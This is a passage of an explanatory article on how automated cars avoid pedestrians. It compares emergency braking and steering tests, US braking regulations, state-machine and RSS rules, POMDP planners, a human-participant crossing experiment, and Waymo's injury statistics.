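The emergency brake's long wait is deliberate. In the 46-metre example, easing off was right whenever the chance of someone stepping out was above 1 in 10,000. An emergency brake with that threshold would make nearly all its full stops for people who were not going to step out, and each stop would jolt the passengers and endanger the vehicles behind. The brake therefore triggers only at a probability about 5,000 times as high.

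*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez et al., 2026) measured how much a car can still do at that stage. In the tests, a real car drove at 50 km/h towards a dummy that crossed at 1.67 m/s from behind an obstruction. A human driver controlled the speed until the software predicted a collision, so the car never slowed for the obstruction itself. The software could then brake or swerve within the car's own lane.

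In one set of runs, the car could use only one of the two manoeuvres at a time, and the obstruction was closer to the lane. The distances below are estimates for a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, assuming that it detects the dummy immediately.

| Obstruction to lane edge | Distance left at 50 km/h | What happened in the tests | Distance left at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 23 m | Braking avoided the dummy more often than steering | 14 m |
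| 1.5 m | 19 m | Steering avoided it more often than braking | 11 m |
| 1.0 m | 15 m | One success, by steering | 9 m |

With the usual 0.5 s delay and 7 m/s² deceleration, the car needs 20.7 m to stop from 50 km/h. This falls between the distances in the first two rows, where braking stopped being the better option. From 30 km/h, the car needs 9.1 m. If it had already slowed to that speed, it could have stopped by braking alone in the first two settings and very nearly in the third, so slowing early would probably have helped more than the steering did.

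When the car could either brake or steer, it avoided the dummy using the intended manoeuvre in 64.7% of the runs designed for braking and 88.2% of those designed for steering. These figures are rough, as they would fit 11 and 15 successes out of 17. When the dummy crossed just ahead of the car but was not on course to hit it, the car still intervened in half the runs. Tolksdorf and colleagues tuned the car to be cautious, accepting such false alarms.

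Even when a manoeuvre failed to prevent a collision, braking always lowered the impact speed, and steering always turned a frontal impact into one with the side of the car. In the cited accident data, pedestrians hit by the side of a car, a metre behind its front, were about half as likely to die or suffer severe injury. The dummy's platform could not stop, but a person might stop before walking into the side of a passing car.

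### Test results and the US braking rule

Nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States now have automatic emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles, and they have now met the last deadline, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. The promise set a low standard. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The obstacle in these tests is another vehicle, not a pedestrian.

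IIHS rates pedestrian braking separately, including at night. The 2027 Kia Telluride and the latest Tesla Model Y earned a "good" rating, the highest of four, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). But many cargo vans and heavy pickups were marginal or poor in the first crash-avoidance ratings for those vehicles, which IIHS (2026) published in October. Two electric delivery vans, from Chevrolet and Rivian, did earn good ratings for pedestrians.

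A stricter federal rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, has existed on paper since May 2024. It requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph, and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

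Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency corrected an error in the test where a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, but left the rule largely unchanged. The industry's main association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate. Under the proposal, described in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, large manufacturers would have until September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small ones until 2032. NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for evidence on false alarms. The 2029 deadline stands unless the change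 is adopted. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd while the government is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles.

Even a car that complied perfectly could still hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van. With the usual delay and braking, a car travelling at 45 mph takes 39 m to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps into its lane closer than that and stays there. The tests also measure how a car responds to a dummy, so a car gets no credit for slowing down where one might be hidden.

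### State machines and safe-distance rules

A state machine divides driving into a few modes and gives a written condition for every switch between them. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, use four modes for a crosswalk without signals. Let v be the car's speed and d its distance from a stopping point 5 m before the crosswalk. The car drives at the speed limit until a pedestrian starts to move towards the crossing. It then goes through these conditions in order:

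1. If the car would get there more than 4 s before she reaches its lane, it drives on.
2. If d is greater than v²/(2 × 2), it can stop comfortably at 2 m/s², so it yields.
3. If d is smaller than that but greater than v²/(2 × 9), it brakes hard.
4. If d is smaller still, it speeds up to clear the crosswalk before she arrives.

Such rules are easy to adapt. In California the car has to wait until the pedestrian has left the whole crosswalk, but in Louisiana only until she has left the car's half of the road. Engineers can switch between the two laws by changing a single number.

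Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more formal set of rules, which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines how much room a car must keep so that a collision would not be its fault. Behind another vehicle, the minimum distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·α·ρ² + (v + α·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where ρ is the car's response time, α the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it can be relied on to apply afterwards. The last term is the distance the vehicle in front needs to stop, from speed v_f with its hardest braking B. If the gap falls below d, the car must respond within ρ and brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again.

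For someone standing in the lane, the last term is zero. With a response time of 0.5 s, α at 2 m/s² and b at 4 m/s², a car at 50 km/h must keep 35 m away. It needs 20.7 m if it brakes at 7 m/s² without accelerating beforehand.

Where visibility is limited, RSS also requires the car to allow for people it cannot see, but only for reasonable behaviour, which includes an upper limit on how fast a pedestrian might move. If someone runs out faster than that, the car is not responsible under RSS. The effect of this limit can be seen in the earlier formula for the highest speed at which a car can always stop or get past, v ≤ 2a(w/u − t). With a gap (w) of 1.5 m beside the van, a delay (t) of 0.5 s and braking (a) of 4 m/s², the formula gives 29 km/h if hidden pedestrians move at up to 1 m/s (u), but only 7 km/h if they move at up to 2 m/s.

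A car that follows RSS slows down before anyone appears, which an emergency brake never does. Unlike a planner, it does not account for how likely someone is to appear. It passes a van outside a school at the end of the day at the same speed as a van on an industrial estate at midnight, unless engineers have set different limits for the two places.

### A planner combined with an emergency brake

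Schratter and colleagues compared their emergency brake with a POMDP planner and with a combination of the two. They used crossing scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, with the car travelling at 50 km/h. In one scenario, an obstruction hides a child. They varied where along the car's front the impact would happen. They added three scenes in which the car did not need to brake: two with a pedestrian who narrowly misses the car and one with an obstruction with nobody behind it.

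| | Emergency brake | POMDP planner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency stops | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Average speed | 43.5 km/h | 30.2 km/h | 32.7 km/h |
| Average deceleration | 8.6 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |

The emergency brake could not stop the car from 50 km/h in time to avoid the child behind the obstruction. The planner could, even though it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², because it had already slowed down. The combined system approached obstructions faster than the planner alone, since the emergency brake could handle a pedestrian appearing suddenly. This raised its average speed by 8% but led to four hard stops. The planner's tuning has to match the braking system, however. When the emergency brake was switched off, a planner tuned to work with it approached the obstruction too fast and hit the pedestrian.

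The table overstates the delay caused by planning, because a pedestrian crosses in most of the scenes and the car should lose time there. But the planner also slowed the car for the two near misses, where the emergency brake correctly did not activate, and for the obstruction with nobody behind it.

Schratter and colleagues tuned the planner on these same scenes, which partly explains the absence of collisions. But their pedestrians follow a fixed script rather than the planner's own model, which makes the test fairer than many. The emergency brake is also stronger than the one assumed in the examples here, and would probably have failed more often if it were weaker.

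### Four modes against a POMDP

Kapania and colleagues tested their four modes against a POMDP based on Thornton's work, in 750 simulated crossings per method. The pedestrian picked a gap in the traffic, 4 s on average, and crossed at a steady 1.2 m/s. Both methods kept a safe distance in every run. The four-mode car lost less time, because the POMDP slowed down even for people who were waiting to let it pass. The POMDP braked more gently when the pedestrian chose a gap of 5 to 6 s. Kapania and colleagues report the results only as graphs, without averages.

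The POMDP was a weak baseline. To limit the number of states, it recorded only whether the pedestrian was in the crosswalk, not her position or speed, so it could not detect when she was still several lanes away. It also relied on the QMDP approximation. The four-mode controller received her exact position and speed, and the moment she began to move. With so little uncertainty left, a POMDP offers hardly any advantage.

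The speed limit in the simulation was 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. At that speed a car stops in under 4 m even with a half-second delay, so it can nearly always stop for someone who steps out. Slowing for a person who is only waiting therefore mostly wastes time, but at 50 km/h the car needs to do so to avoid hitting people who step out.

The four-mode controller, by contrast, has no mode for slowing down before a pedestrian moves, and it would fail at 50 km/h. If a pedestrian stepped into the lane 15 m ahead, the car would be 10 m from its stopping point but would need 10.7 m to stop, braking at 9 m/s². The fourth condition would then apply, and the car would accelerate towards her.

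Kapania and colleagues also ran six trials with a real car at up to 25 km/h, using a virtual pedestrian whose position the software received directly. They tested only the four-mode controller. In the hard-braking trial, a lag in the brakes made the car overshoot its stopping point by nearly 2.5 m, about half of the 5 m margin before the crosswalk.

*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) compares a state machine with three POMDP solvers for advising a human driver to stop, yield or go. The tests used 60 simulated four-way junctions with up to three other vehicles, and pedestrians appeared 12–25% of the time. About a third of the junctions were deliberately difficult, with more drivers running stop signs or arriving at the same moment.

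| | State machine | QMDP | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 61.7% | 93.3% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Correct advice | 61.7% | 78.3% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| Vehicles that crossed without unnecessary delay | 40.0% | 35.0% | 42.3% | 35.0% |

The state machine crashes in more than a third of its runs, so it is not a realistic example of rule-based driving. The researchers wrote it as a baseline, and it follows right-of-way rules that other drivers in the simulation sometimes break. The gap shows that those rules work badly under uncertainty, but a rule to wait whenever the junction is unclear might have closed much of it. The differences among the three solvers are small for a sample of 60 junctions.

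The paper's figures also conflict. The text gives POMCP's collision-free rate as about 97.5%. It reports that the state machine predicted other drivers' intentions correctly less than 60% of the time, but the table gives 84.3%. The text lists 0.03 to 0.05 s per decision for POMCP and 0.001 to 0.002 s for the state machine, but the table gives about 0.02 s for both. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much computation planning needs.

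Weak baselines are common in this field. The studies by Bai and colleagues and by Aryan and colleagues both used them. A planner can also gain an unfair advantage when the simulated pedestrians move according to its own model, as they did in the tests of *PORCA*.

### Three controllers in front of real people

Simulated pedestrians cannot tell engineers which controller people prefer to meet. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, let about two dozen people cross a marked street in a dark room while a projector showed an approaching car. Sensors tracked their movements, and they used a joystick to indicate how strongly they meant to cross. The car used one of three controllers:

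- A non-interactive controller stopped for anyone near the crossing when the time to collision was short, and waited for a fixed time.
- A rule-based controller also considered the joystick, for example by yielding when the intention was above 0.5.
- A predictive controller planned several steps ahead with a model of how the pedestrian would respond to the car.

In the predictive controller's model, the pedestrian walks at

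v_ref / (1 + exp(c − T))

where v_ref is her normal speed, T is how many seconds later than her the car would arrive, and c is how cautious she is. When T equals c, she walks at half her normal speed. The controller chooses accelerations that balance comfort, speed and distance from her, and replans as she moves. It is a form of model predictive control and not a POMDP, because it keeps no belief about what she intends. The joystick supplies that.

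The main results come from encounters in which participants hesitated at the roadside and then either crossed or let the car go first.

| | Non-interactive | Rule-based | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until one side had passed, participant crosses | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Time until one side had passed, car goes first | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 14 | 5 |
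| Average rating out of 15 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

The rule-based controller did at least as well as the predictive one. Its apparent lead of nearly 9 s in the first row was not statistically significant, because a few very long encounters raised the predictive controller's average. In those encounters, the pedestrian hesitated midway and the car kept adjusting its speed. Several participants could not tell the two controllers apart.

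The rule-based and predictive controllers differed significantly only in average time to collision when the car went first, which was 7.9 s for the rule-based controller and 7.6 s for the predictive one. Varga and colleagues describe this as a slight advantage for prediction, but they define a longer time as safer, so the difference favours the rules.

Both interactive controllers left smaller safety margins than the non-interactive one, but the difference in averages is inflated because the non-interactive car spent much of its time standing still, and the calculated time to collision for a stationary car is very long. Some participants felt safest with the non-interactive car, and one found it too slow but thought misunderstandings would matter less with it.

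Prediction had little opportunity to help in this experiment because there was only one pedestrian, nothing hid her, and the car received her intention through a joystick. The researchers also tuned both interactive controllers by the same method, which probably made them more alike. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two are equally good, but it suggests that a few rules may be enough at a simple crossing where the car already has the pedestrian's intention.

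### When planning is worth its cost

The penalties from the 46-metre example help explain these mixed results. Suppose a car passes many vans, and the chance that someone steps out is 1 in 100,000 at nine out of ten of them and 1 in 1,000 at the rest. Slowing has a penalty of 1 unit, and a collision has a penalty of 10,000.

| Method | Average cost per van | Collisions per million vans |
|---|---|---|
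| Emergency brake only | 1.09 | 109 |
| Rule: slow at every van | 1.00 | 0 |
| Planner with correct probabilities | 0.19 | 9 |
| Planner whose probabilities are 100 times too low | 1.09 | 109 |

The planner has the lowest cost because it slows only at the risky vans. A rule could do the same if an engineer knew which vans were risky, for instance because they all stood near schools. Planning is therefore most useful where the risk varies from place to place in ways nobody has written down, or changes within seconds as the car sees more of the street.

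Here the planner saves time but is less safe than the simple rule. The rule prevents all the collisions, while the planner allows nine because the collision penalty is too low to justify slowing down everywhere. If the penalty were a million units per collision, the planner would slow at every van, as the rule does. A planner with badly wrong probabilities has no advantage and is far more dangerous than the rule.

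Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was. Vec-QMDP produces a plan in 14 ms. Tolksdorf and colleagues' car took about 1.1 ms to generate a possible swerve and assess its risk, so it could consider about 120 swerves every 200 ms. A state machine still needs far less time because it only compares a few numbers.

Rule-based controllers are easier to check than planners that act on beliefs. The four-mode controller's fault at 50 km/h was found with one line of arithmetic, because every switch between modes has a written condition. With RSS, an investigator can check from a car's log whether it kept the required distance at each moment. The planner of Schratter and colleagues has about 1.5 million states, and its action depends on a belief over them. Engineers can test such a policy in simulation, but they cannot read through it for mistakes.

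A rule can limit the damage from a wrong probability by setting the highest speed allowed beside an obstruction, while the planner chooses any speed up to that limit. The planner can then slow further outside a school, but it cannot exceed the limit even if it wrongly estimates that nobody is there. The car would still need an emergency brake for hazards that neither the rule nor the planner accounts for.

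### The injury record of robotaxis

Waymo has published the most extensive injury record for driverless cars. In 2025 the company reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The analysis covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. It is Waymo's own, and it predates the collision in Santa Monica. The independent IIHS also reports that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but that finding is not specific to pedestrians.

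These comparisons test a whole service against human drivers. Waymo's cars have sensors that work in the dark and cover every direction, they have no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone, and they operate only where the company chooses. A car with those advantages might injure far fewer pedestrians even if its software only braked for people it had already detected. Waymo also has not described its planner in enough detail to show how much it relies on rules, learned behaviour or explicit calculations of risk.

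Comparing robotaxi companies would not settle the question either, because their sensors, cities and speeds differ as well as their planners. A fair test would put two planners in identical cars and assign them to trips at random, but it would need a very large fleet. Suppose one planner injures a pedestrian every 10 million miles and the other half as often. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, each planner would have to drive about 450 million miles, roughly eight times the distance in Waymo's 2025 analysis. Together, the two would injure nearly 70 pedestrians.
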